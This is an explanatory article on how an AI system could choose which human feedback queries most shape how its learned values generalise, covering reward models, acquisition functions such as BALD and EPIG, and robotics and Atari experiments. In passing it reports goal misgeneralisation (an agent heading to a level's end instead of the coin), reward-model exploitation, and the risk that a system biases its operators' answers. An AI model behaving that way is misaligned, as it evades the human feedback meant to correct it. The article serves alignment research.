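# How an AI system could choose the human feedback that most affects how its values generalise

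## What does it mean for an AI to choose its own questions about values?

Developers teach AI systems which behaviour people regard as good or bad largely by collecting human judgements about examples. The examples can't cover everything a system will later meet, so the system has to extend those judgements to new cases. Value generalisation is how it does this, meaning which features of the judged cases it carries over to new ones and which it drops. People can judge only a limited number of cases, so it matters which ones they see. In active learning, the system chooses the cases for people to judge, and each question it asks them is called a query. The proposal for values is that a system should choose the queries whose answers would most change its later judgements on important matters.

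### Learning values from comparisons

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of documents. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates two kinds of fine-tuning data with a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. A demonstration gives the model one good reply, in which the student apologises, explains and offers a new date. A comparison adds a worse reply, in which the student says he was busy and the professor will have to live with it, and records that a person ranked the polite reply higher.

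Comparisons can then train a reward model, a second model that gives every response a numerical score. The usual starting point, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, is the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It makes the probability that a judge picks response A over response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

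Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being chosen, and a response that leads by 2 has a probability of about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, fine-tunes the language model directly on the recorded choices, without a separate reward model.

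Preference data no longer comes only from human comparisons. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* describes Constitutional AI, a method from December 2022 in which a model uses a list of principles to revise its own outputs and generate preference data. Like a set of human comparisons, a list of principles is finite, and somebody has to extend it to cases its writers did not foresee.

### Why the judgements leave values open

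The formula above depends only on differences in score. Suppose a feature *z* has the same value in both members of every pair that people judged. Then the scores *r* and *r + wz* predict the same choices for any weight *w*, because *wz* cancels out of every difference. The judgements therefore provide no evidence about whether *w* is positive or negative. If the system later meets a pair that differs in *z*, its ranking may depend on a weight that the human judgements did not determine.

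Zeng and colleagues note that more than one reward function generally maximises the likelihood of the preference data. Some differences between these functions are harmless. For example, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the ranking of those responses unchanged. Problems arise when the functions differ over features that did not vary across the judged cases, or varied only together with something else.

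Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how much equally good reward models can disagree. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, producing 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes. On familiar data, the 25 performed almost equally well. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on comparisons of helpful dialogue averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The researchers then used the reward models to pick the best of 16 candidate responses. Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time. Some of those picks were presumably near-ties, but not all, because reward models from other pretraining runs scored a given model's top-ranked responses significantly lower than that model did. These models are tiny by 2026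 standards, though the disagreement did not disappear as size increased within the range tested.

In an agent, the same gap can produce goal misgeneralisation, which *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines as the competent pursuit of an undesired goal that led to good performance in training and leads to bad performance in new situations. It can happen even when the developers specified the goal correctly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In an example from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin and for nothing else, but it learned to go to the end of the level. Doing so also collected the coin in training, but not reliably afterwards. Something similar happens in language models. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes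 two models that generalised to different values after identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences, because earlier training had tied those preferences to affordability in one and to pro-American values in the other.

If a person had judged one case with the coin in the middle of the level, that judgment would have distinguished the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level, but someone would have had to think of including that case.

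### Choosing cases instead of drawing them at random

The usual way to collect judgements is to have people label cases drawn at random, but many of those labels repeat what the model could already infer. An active learner starts with a few labelled cases, often drawn at random because the early model is too weak to choose well, as IEEE's *Active learning* notes. It then ranks a pool of unlabelled cases by how informative a label would be, asks a person to label the top ones, retrains and repeats.

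*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives two small examples in which a classifier learns more from labels on the points it is least certain about than from random labels. When separating 400 artificial points into two groups, it reached an accuracy of 0.7 with thirty random labels and 0.9 with thirty labels on uncertain points. When telling baseball documents from hockey documents, it reached 0.730 and 0.810 with the same number of labels. The gain can be far larger in theory. *Two faces of active learning* (Dasgupta) describes points on a line, with a single threshold separating the negatives from the positives. A learner that repeatedly requests the label at the midpoint of the remaining interval needs about 20 labels where random labelling needs a million.

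These results are about saving labels, which is only one reason people want an AI system to ask good questions. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* recommends active learning for this purpose, so that people judge the cases most likely to be informative rather than every case or a random subset. The method succeeds if the system reaches the same accuracy with fewer human judgements.

An AI can also ask questions for a different purpose, to get help with the task it is doing. *Alignment between human and agent* (2025) compares language models with a knowledgeable friend, who tries to work out what you want and may ask clarifying questions before answering. For more autonomous systems, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, discuss a learner that pauses to consult a human operator when its training data leave serious doubt about the right action.

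A system may also ask questions to settle how its values will extend to important cases later, which is the purpose of the proposal. The email assistant could save labels by asking about replies on the border between polite and curt, and could help the student by asking why the assignment was late. To settle how its values generalise, it might ask whether a false excuse that spares everyone's feelings is better than an awkward truth. The student may not need that answer, and it may not improve accuracy on ordinary emails, so the question would seem wasted to anyone measuring only labels saved on emails. But the answer could affect how the system later reports a bad diagnosis or a failed safety test.

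### Soares and the question about brains

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the problem behind this third purpose in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), a technical report on how a highly capable machine could learn what its operators value. He begins with goals that people write by hand. In 2001, Bill Hibbard had suggested training a simple recogniser of positive emotion in human faces, voices and body language, and building a system whose actions would lead to as much recognised emotion as possible. Soares compares the possible outcomes by the number of human-shaped objects that appear happy, their average size and their average moral worth. Almost all human experience lies in a small region where these objects are about two metres tall and are people. The number is highest outside that region, because smaller objects can be more numerous, and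 the smallest things that can mimic a smile have little moral worth. A system that maximises the number would therefore produce vast numbers of small animatronic figures. It has no reason to preserve size or moral worth, because neither appears in its goal. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

Soares argues that learning values from examples can fail in the same way as writing a rule by hand, even though training works for recognising cats, where programmers cannot write down a rule either. Suppose people rate real cases of happy humans highly and real cases of pointless suffering poorly. The simplest rule that fits may again be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. A developer could easily forget to include an animatronic figure with a low rating, because the point seems too obvious to need an example. In the notation used earlier, having a mind is a feature *z* that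 never varied among the happy figures in the training set.

Soares compares this with an old parable about a classifier for spotting tanks hidden in woods. The photographers took the pictures of empty woods on a sunny day and the pictures with tanks on a cloudy one. The classifier learned to recognise brightness, so it did extremely well on test pictures taken in the same weather and poorly on new ones. The story may never have happened, but Taylor and colleagues report a similar case from the laboratory of the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, where a classifier distinguished types of bug on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles in the slides, which had changed from one day to the next.

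Soares concludes that a safe learner must be able to find plausibly relevant dimensions on which it has no training data and ask its operators about them. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which he wrote with Benja Fallenstein, calls this ambiguity identification and describes a useful query as a case that resembles earlier training data but differs along the ambiguous dimension. For the happy figures, that would be something that looks and sounds like a contented person but has no brain. Taylor and colleagues work through a version of the tank story in which all the US tanks appear under cloud and all the Soviet ones in sunshine. An active learner would keep both "US tank" and "dark picture" as hypotheses and ask about a US tank in sunshine, since that one label would rule out "dark picture".

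Finding ambiguities is not enough, because almost everything about a situation is ambiguous to a learner that starts out knowing nothing about people. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second. It doesn't ask whether brains are necessary until "long after the programmers lost interest".

Soares's imaginary system lacks a way to prioritise its questions, and needing fewer queries to settle each one would not supply it. Suppose the data leave fifty dimensions open and the operators will answer ten queries. A learner that needs one query per dimension, but takes the dimensions in arbitrary order, has a one-in-five chance of reaching the question about brains. A learner that needs five queries per dimension, but starts with brains, is certain to settle it. Uncertainty alone cannot determine the order, since the learner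 may be exactly as unsure about wind as about brains.

Dasgupta describes a case in which a learner that queries the wrong points does worse than it could, even with unlimited labels. The points lie on a line in four groups, and the two outer groups hold 90% of them. A learner that always queries the point nearest its current boundary can end up querying only one of the small inner groups. It never checks the other inner group, which it confidently mislabels, and it ends with an error of 5% when 2.5% was achievable.

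Soares offered a thought experiment but did not test it, and his example is now dated. A present-day language model has read a great deal about what people care about and is unlikely to rank wind above brains. Soares anticipated this. He suggested that a system with a good enough model of humans might already have the information it needs to order its questions, and that the difficulty would be making it use that information correctly. I expect the hard choices now to be between features that all plausibly matter, such as honesty, consent and avoiding harm. A developer who knows that people care about all of them still doesn't know which answer would most change what a particular model does later.

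### What a solution needs

To put the right questions first, a system needs four things. One is a target distribution, which lists the later questions that matter and gives some idea of how often each will arise. Taylor and colleagues observe that active-learning methods usually assume either a very simple hypothesis class (the set of possible value functions the learner can consider) or test cases from a distribution the learner can already sample. Neither assumption suits a system that will act in a changing world. In their tank example, the Soviets might learn of the detector and start disguising their tanks as American ones.

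Before anyone answers, the system also needs to estimate how each possible answer would change its judgements on those later questions. This is a short calculation when there is a single unknown weight *w*. It is harder for a language model with billions of parameters, where an example about excuses in emails may or may not change how the model handles a medical report.

The AI's questions must also be ones that people can answer. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which a learner generated its own images of handwritten characters for people to label, and many of the images contained no recognisable symbol. People could be equally unable to answer a question about a remote moral case. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, urge caution about using active learning to learn people's moral preferences.

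Finally, the system must not bias the answers. Soares points out that if a system's ratings of outcomes depend on its model of its operators, it may rate highly those actions that make the operators' preferences easier to fulfil. Forbidding the system to affect its operators would not solve this, because any query affects the person who answers it in some way.

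## How can a question be scored by its effect on later judgements?

A system that chooses its own queries needs an acquisition function, a formula that scores each possible query. The system then asks the one with the highest score. This formula determines whether Soares's imaginary system asks first about wind or about brains.

Suppose the system is 50% sure that wind matters to people and 90% sure that brains do, and treats the two beliefs as unrelated. Of the questions it will face later, 5% depend on whether wind matters and 95% on whether brains do. It can ask a person about either one and will get a correct answer.

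### Uncertainty about the answer

Uncertainty sampling, the simplest acquisition function, picks the query whose answer the system is least able to predict. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

$$H[p(y \mid x)] = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is a query, *y* is a possible answer, and *p(y | x)* is the probability that the system assigns to that answer. The logarithm is to base 2, so entropy is measured in bits. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely, and 0 when the system assigns one answer a probability of 1. The direct query about wind therefore scores 1 bit. The direct query about brains scores −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, so the system chooses the query about wind.

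Uncertainty sampling also favours noisy queries. Suppose the system can ask about brains indirectly, through a case so complicated that the answer correctly indicates whether brains matter only 80% of the time. The system then expects an answer indicating that brains matter with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which has an entropy of 0.83 bits. This query scores higher than the direct one, even though both concern the same fact and the direct one would settle it. A query that people answered by tossing a coin would score a full bit. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) attributes this fault to not separating uncertainty in the model from uncertainty in the observations, and cites toy demonstrations in which such a learner keeps querying the noisiest regions.

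### Information about the parameters

A better score measures how much the answer would teach. Let *θ* stand for the model's parameters, the unknown quantities that fix its judgements. In the example these are two facts, whether wind matters and whether brains matter. In a neural network they are the weights. The system's beliefs about them, given all the answers so far, form a probability distribution *p(θ)*, which statisticians call the posterior. Expected information gain, a measure that the statistician Dennis Lindley introduced in 1956, is the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior:

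$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid x)}\big[H[p(\theta \mid x, y)]\big]$$

The term *p(θ | x, y)* is the posterior after the person has given answer *y* to query *x*, and 𝔼 takes an average over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability. In this form the score is expensive, because the system must work out a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate query. Houlsby and colleagues used a rearrangement that needs only the current posterior:

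$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = H[p(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[H[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big]$$

The two formulas are equal because an answer carries as much information about the parameters as the parameters carry about the answer. The first term is the score from uncertainty sampling. The second is the noise, which is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the system knew the parameters. A query scores highly when each plausible setting of the parameters gives a confident prediction but the predictions disagree, which is why the method is called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD).

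The coin-toss query now scores 1 − 1 = 0. The indirect query about brains scores 0.83 − 0.72 = 0.10 bits, where 0.72 is the entropy of an answer that is right 80% of the time. The direct query still scores 0.47 bits, because its answer contains no noise.

BALD applies to comparisons as well as single labels. Houlsby and colleagues use a preference model much like Bradley–Terry and treat each pair of items as one input with a yes-or-no label. An AI system can therefore use the same formula to choose which two responses to show a judge.

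It still ranks wind first, at 1 bit against 0.47. Houlsby and colleagues defend scoring information without regard to its purpose by arguing that a learner may not know in advance which cases it will meet or how serious its mistakes will be. They also describe a partial remedy, in which the user separates the parameters of interest from the nuisance parameters and BALD scores only information about the parameters of interest. Somebody who already knew that wind was a nuisance could use this to get the right order, but the system in the example doesn't have that knowledge.

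### How parameter information can be useless

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, prove that the mismatch between information about parameters and information about the predictions that matter has no upper limit. In their example, a learner estimates an unknown curve but needs its height only between 0 and 1 on the horizontal axis. The learner assumes that the heights at two points have a correlation of *e* to the power of minus the squared distance between them, so points three units apart are almost unrelated. It takes noisy measurements at *M*, 2*M*, 3*M* and so on up to *M*². As *M* grows, the measurements get farther from one another and from the region between 0 and 1. Each then yields about half a bit about the whole curve, because the measurements are almost unrelated. The total information about the curve's parameters goes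 to infinity, while the information about the heights between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

A system learning values could do the same by asking about new and increasingly strange situations that are irrelevant to any decision it will later make. BALD tends to favour such queries because plausible models disagree most about unusual cases.

### Information about later judgements

Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) measures the information that an answer gives about later judgements instead of parameters. Its authors, Bickford Smith and colleagues, write it as:

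$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p_*(x_*)\,p(y \mid x)}\big[H[p(y_* \mid x_*)] - H[p(y_* \mid x_*, x, y)]\big]$$

Here *x*₍*₎ is a later question, *y*₍*₎ is the judgement on it, and *p*₍*₎ is the target distribution from which later questions come. To compute the score, the system draws a later question at random and measures its own uncertainty about the right judgement. It then supposes that a person gives a particular answer to the query, updates on that answer, and measures the uncertainty again. The score is the average fall in uncertainty over many later questions and all possible answers to the query.

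In the example, a direct answer about wind removes 1 bit of uncertainty from 5% of later questions and none from the rest, so its EPIG is 0.05 bits. A direct answer about brains removes 0.47 bits from 95% of them, so its EPIG is 0.45 bits. This reverses the order, with the direct query about brains scoring nine times higher than the one about wind. Even the indirect query about brains scores higher than the direct query about wind, at about 0.10 bits (0.95 × 0.105).

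The idea goes back to *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (MacKay, 1992), which derived several criteria for choosing data, depending on what the learner should gain information about. In *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning*, Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021) identify EPIG with MacKay's mean marginal information gain. MacKay averaged over a fixed set of inputs and used a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, whereas Bickford Smith and colleagues average over a distribution of inputs and allow almost any probabilistic model. Kirsch and colleagues also show that the query with the highest EPIG minimises the model's expected log loss on later questions, calculated from the model's own beliefs.

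The system can draw a sample of plausible parameter settings, instead of retraining itself on every hypothetical answer, and check whether the settings that predict "yes" to the query also tend to predict "yes" to the later question. If they do, the answer to one is evidence about the other. The query scores zero if the two predictions vary independently. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies the score to a model with frozen weights and gives the exact condition for a zero score, which is that no possible answer would change the later judgement. The score takes more computation than BALD needs for classification. With *K* parameter settings and *M* later questions, the computation grows with *M* × *K* instead of *K*.

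### What happened when learners used the two scores

Bickford Smith and colleagues first compared BALD, EPIG and random choice on an artificial task in which the learner sorted points on a plane into two classes. The learner began with four labels and could choose more from a pool of 100,000 points until it had used a budget of 50 labels. Over 100 runs, BALD did far worse than random choice because it kept choosing points at the extreme edges, where test points were rare. EPIG did well with the same pool. Enlarging the pool made BALD worse, even though the new points came from the same source, because a larger pool contains more unusual points to choose from.

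The researchers then tested the methods on telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, running each method 20 times with a budget of 300 labels. EPIG matched or beat BALD on all three datasets, with both random forests and neural networks. They also built three tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. In the first, all ten digits were equally common in the pool and the test. In the second, 5 to 9 were each ten times as common in the pool as 0 to 4, while the test stayed balanced. In the third, the network had to distinguish only 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits, so about four-fifths of the images were irrelevant. EPIG beat BALD and random choice on all three tasks, and its lead over BALD was widest on the third.

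That third task is the closest to value learning, where most of the questions a system could ask concern things that will never matter. But the experiment gave the learner true labels and a clear idea of relevance, and people's answers about values don't provide either as readily. It is somewhat reassuring that EPIG still performed well on the digit tasks when the researchers withheld the target distribution and drew the later questions from the pool. Deciding which later questions should count is harder for values.

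### Cases that the system cannot ask about

The cases that matter most may be ones that nobody can judge directly. Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, therefore separate the cases a learner can query from the cases on which it must predict well. For functions of the same general kind as the unknown curve above, they prove a limit on the remaining uncertainty after *n* queries:

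$$\sigma_n^2(x_*) \le \eta^2(x_*) + C\,\frac{\gamma(n)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The left side is the variance of the learner's prediction on a later case. On the right, *η*² is the variance that would remain if the learner knew the truth about every case it could query, *C* is a constant, and *γ(n)* is the most information about the target cases that any *n* available queries could provide. For many common models, the second term shrinks to zero as queries accumulate, but *η*² does not shrink. For example, if the answers to every possible email question are compatible both with brains mattering and with brains not mattering, a system that can ask only about emails will stay unsure about brains however well it chooses its questions.

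In the same researchers' simulations, learners that aimed to reduce uncertainty about the target cases did so faster than learners that used uncertainty sampling. They also did better than a learner that applied uncertainty sampling only to the target cases, because some useful evidence came from other cases. An AI system preparing for a future dilemma may therefore learn more from a question about a different situation.

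Targeting a few judgements can also sharply reduce the number of queries needed. Tosh, Tec and Tansey (2022), in *Targeted Active Learning for Probabilistic Models*, consider a linear model with *d* unknown weights. Learning all of them takes at least on the order of *d* observations, but learning *k* of them takes on the order of *k*, given enough unlabelled cases to choose from. If fifty weights were unknown but only three affected the judgements that matter, ten queries could be enough to learn those three, but not all fifty.

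### Information that changes no decision

EPIG counts every reduction in uncertainty, including reductions that leave the system acting exactly as before. The expected value of information counts only better decisions:

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid x)}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta) \mid x, y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)]$$

*U(a, θ)* measures how good action *a* is if the parameters are *θ*. The first term is the result the system can expect if it hears the answer and then picks the best action. The last term is the best result it can expect if it acts now.

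Suppose the system faces a decision that depends on whether brains matter, and a mistake either way means a loss of 1,000. It is 90% sure that they do, so it acts accordingly and expects to lose 100. A direct answer would remove that loss, so the direct query is worth 100. The indirect query is worth nothing because the system would take the same action after either answer, leaving its expected loss at 100. A "yes" raises its confidence that brains matter from 90% to 97%, and a "no" lowers it to 0.18/0.26, or 69%, which is still above one half.

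Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, explain how the two scores are related. Let *z* be the fact at stake and ℓ(*z*, *a*) the loss from action *a*. The lowest expected loss that the system can achieve with its present beliefs is

$$h_\ell[p(z)] = \min_a \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}[\ell(z,a)]$$

and the score of a query is the expected fall in *h*. If the action is to state a probability for each judgement, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true one, then *h* is Shannon entropy and the score is EPIG. If the action is a choice with a cost of 1,000 for a mistake, then *h* is 1,000 times the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, and the score is the expected value of information.

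The shapes of these two functions explain the difference between 0.10 bits and nothing. An answer moves the system's confidence up or down, but the possible new values always average out to the old one. Entropy is a curve that bulges upwards, so any such spread lowers the average entropy. The cost function is two straight lines that meet at 50%. Confidences of 97% and 69% lie on the same line, so the average cost does not change.

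Two queries can therefore yield the same amount of information but differ in value. Suppose a person gives a clear, correct answer to the direct question about brains 22% of the time and otherwise declines. This query also yields about 0.10 bits, but it saves about 22, because the rare clear answer is strong enough to reverse the decision.

Economists have argued over this gap since Radner and Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that a small amount of information may be worth nothing. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) argues that, under a natural measure of the quantity of information, even the first small amount is valuable in any non-trivial decision. But the paper finds that this result almost always reverses when the information takes the form least useful to the decision-maker. A system that depends on human answers can't freely choose their form, so it may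 well get answers that are worthless in small amounts.

If every mistake in the example counts as a loss of 1,000, the wind query scores 25, which is the average reduction in expected loss per later question across the whole target distribution. Without the query, the system would be guessing on 5% of those questions, with an expected loss of 500 on each.

| Query | Uncertainty sampling (bits) | BALD (bits) | EPIG (bits) | Expected saving per later question |
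|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, direct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 25 |
| Brains, direct | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 95 |
| Brains, indirect | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some mistakes matter more than others. Huang and colleagues propose a weighted EPIG, in which the user states how much accuracy matters for each possible outcome. They tested the same weighting in a version that measures uncertainty by variance, on a curve-fitting task where errors counted for more at higher values. After 25 queries, averaged over 25 runs, the weighted loss was 343 with random choice, 107 with the unweighted score and 72 with the weighted score. On ordinary squared error, the weighted score did worse than random choice (1.59 against 0.92), while the unweighted score reached 0.34. A score weighted for one set of priorities can therefore choose queries badly for another, and the formula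 includes no check on the user's weights.

### Planning more than one question ahead

The calculation gives the indirect query about brains no value only because it stops after one answer. If the system asks two such questions and the errors in the answers are independent, there is a 0.10 probability that both answers will be "no". The system's confidence that brains matter then falls to 36%, and it changes its decision, which lowers its average loss in that case from 640 to 360. The two queries together therefore reduce the expected loss by 0.10 × 280 = 28, and a third would reduce it by another 16. The errors must be independent because two people who share a misconception provide no more evidence than one of them.

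*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) calls the one-step calculation myopic because it assumes that the system will make only one more observation, even when it could make many. Decision analysts accept this assumption because an exact calculation would have to value every possible sequence of observations. A pool of 1,000 queries contains about 10³⁰ sequences of ten, even before counting the possible answers. Heckerman and colleagues avoid this enumeration by using the statistical regularities of large samples to approximate the value of a whole set of observations.

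A one-step method is safe when queries have diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that each one helps less the more the system has already asked. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) cites a proof that repeatedly choosing the best next query then achieves at least 63% of what the best possible set of queries would. The paper also proves that the value of information for decisions lacks this property, even in very simple models, because it may take several observations to justify a change of action. In the example, the first indirect query about brains saves 0 and the second saves 28, while their EPIG falls from 0.10 to 0.08 bits.

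Looking only one step ahead can greatly reduce the total saving. Suppose people cannot answer the direct question about brains, and the system has two queries left. A system that maximises the one-step expected saving asks about wind, which is worth 25. By its measure, nothing else is then worth asking. A better plan starts with the indirect question about brains. If the answer is "yes" (probability 0.74), the system uses its second query to ask about wind. If the answer is "no", it asks about brains again. The first branch contributes 0.74 × 25 = 18.5, and the second contributes 95% of the 28 found above, or 26.6. The whole plan therefore saves about 45.

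A system that maximised EPIG at each step would follow this better plan. It would start with brains, at 0.10 bits against 0.05. After a "yes", another indirect query about brains would score only 0.03 bits, so the system would switch to wind. After a "no", that query would score 0.23 bits, so the system would ask about brains again. Unlike the one-step value of information, EPIG counts partial progress towards changing a decision, which is a practical reason to prefer an information score even when decisions are what ultimately matter.

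EPIG can be short-sighted too, because it scores each question on its own. Suppose the system asks whether a brainless figure deserves the same treatment as a second case, and it is evenly split on how to treat that second case. Neither this answer nor an answer about the second case reveals anything about the figure by itself, but together they settle how to treat it. If only the figure matters later, EPIG scores each question at zero. *ALINE* (2025) extends the score to the total information from a sequence of queries and trains a policy to choose the sequence, which would in principle detect such pairs.

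Planning also affects how widely a system should spread its questions. Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, study a learner with a fixed number of measurements and many options that look the same at the start. The learner often does better to ignore some options completely and concentrate on the rest than to measure them all equally. A system that can collect only a few more human answers might similarly do better to settle one moral question than to get one inconclusive answer on each of twenty.

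### What the formulas assume

The scores depend on the target distribution, but in the example the ranking of the queries is fairly robust to errors in it. EPIG would rank the wind query first only if wind made up more than 32% of later questions, instead of the 5% in the example. The ranking would be much less robust if the two topics were closer in frequency or the system were surer about brains.

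The system's probabilities must also be calibrated, which means that things it considers 90% likely turn out to be true about 90% of the time. If the system were 99.9% sure that brains matter, or 99.9% sure that they don't, a direct answer would be worth only 0.01 bits of EPIG and the question about wind would rank first. A system that is confidently wrong about something important therefore gives a low score to the question that would correct it. *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (2026) makes the general point that expected information gain is the right criterion only relative to the learner's current approximation of the posterior.

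Finally, the true values must lie within the hypothesis class. If every value function the system can consider depends only on whether a figure looks happy, they all predict the same answer to a question about brains, so BALD, EPIG and the expected value of information all give that question a score of zero. Hübotter and colleagues partly relax this assumption. Their error bounds also hold for a fixed true function that the model did not generate, provided it is regular enough in a precise mathematical sense, but nobody knows whether human values are. MacKay noted in 1992 that all his criteria assume a correct hypothesis space, and that this "may prove to be their main weakness".

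## What have robots and game-playing agents gained by choosing their questions?

Researchers first tested these ideas on simulated robots and video games, where they could use a known score to check what a system had learned about the reward. Around 2012, researchers were choosing preference queries for small problems whose rewards depended on hand-coded features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to neural networks, using the same Bradley–Terry model that developers later applied to language models.

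### Asking where reward models disagree

In Christiano and colleagues' method, a person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A reward model learns from these choices, and the agent trains on the model's scores. To choose the clips, the system samples ten times as many pairs as it will show. Three reward models predict which clip the person will prefer in each pair, and the system shows the pairs on which their predictions vary most. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) writes this variation as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of reward models that favour the first clip. If each of the three models counts only as favouring one clip or the other, the value is 0 when they all agree and 2/9 when they don't, so it cannot rank the pairs on which they disagree.

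With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. The researchers then used simulated answers to compare the disagreement rule with random queries. They used 700 answers per robotics task, averaging five runs, and 5,500 answers for each of seven Atari games, averaging three runs. The disagreement rule improved performance on some tasks, made no significant difference on others and worsened performance on the rest. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation and said they would ideally choose queries by expected value of information.

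The timing of the queries also mattered. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, because the early clips did not cover the situations the agent reached once it had improved. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, dropped the disagreement rule, which they found did no better than random selection and slowed down updates to the reward model. Labels were also cheap in this setting. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for 5,000 human comparisons at the US minimum wage, so halving the number of comparisons would have saved $18.

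Clarke's Oxford master's dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (2019), tested seven possible explanations for the mixed results. On CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, none of four acquisition functions did significantly better than random selection. About 30 comparisons were enough to solve the task, but Clarke expected the uncertainty estimates to be poor until the reward model had about 50. The estimates still helped when Clarke filled half the pool with copies of a single pair. Random selection did much worse because it kept choosing the copies, while BALD was not significantly affected.

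Clarke found that BALD needed fewer comparisons than random selection to solve a task on a 4 × 4 grid with a goal cell and a lava cell, although the experiment used only three random seeds. When the agent moved at random, about 95% of its one-step clips earned nothing, 1% reached the goal and 4% hit the lava, so about 90% of random pairs would compare two clips that earned nothing. Choosing ten pairs at a time instead of one made BALD worse, because pairs that are informative individually can provide the same information.

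Clarke concludes that active learning helps when a task needs many comparisons and the pool contains enough informative behaviour. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random almost never overtakes another car, so the pool contains no clips of good driving for an acquisition function to select.

Researchers still use disagreement. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) cites work from 2024 and 2026 that uses it to select comparisons from fixed pools of responses. The paper's own method trains one model to write the alternative that a response is compared with, and uses disagreement to steer a second model away from responses that exploit weaknesses in the reward models.

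### Questions that people can answer

A query can also fail because people cannot tell the options apart. Many robotics researchers used volume removal, which picks the query expected to eliminate the largest share of the possible reward functions. In the notation used earlier, its score is

$$\mathrm{VR}(x) = 1 - \sum_y p(y \mid x)^2$$

With two options, the highest possible volume removal score is one half, which a query reaches whenever the robot considers both answers equally likely. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a query offering the same behaviour twice therefore gets the top score, even though the answer reveals nothing. This is another form of uncertainty sampling's coin-toss problem. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring query usually stopped at a more informative one.

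Even when the options differ, they may be too close for a person to judge. Suppose a household robot does not know how fast to reach for a plate and considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be right. If it chose questions by volume removal, it would ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. If it chose them by information gain, it would avoid such questions, because information gain subtracts the uncertainty in the person's own answer.

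Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, with 100 simulated users. Information gain learned the reward faster on all four. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions than to those chosen by volume removal, and slightly fewer than to random ones.

The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The study did not include random questions, so it shows an advantage only over volume removal.

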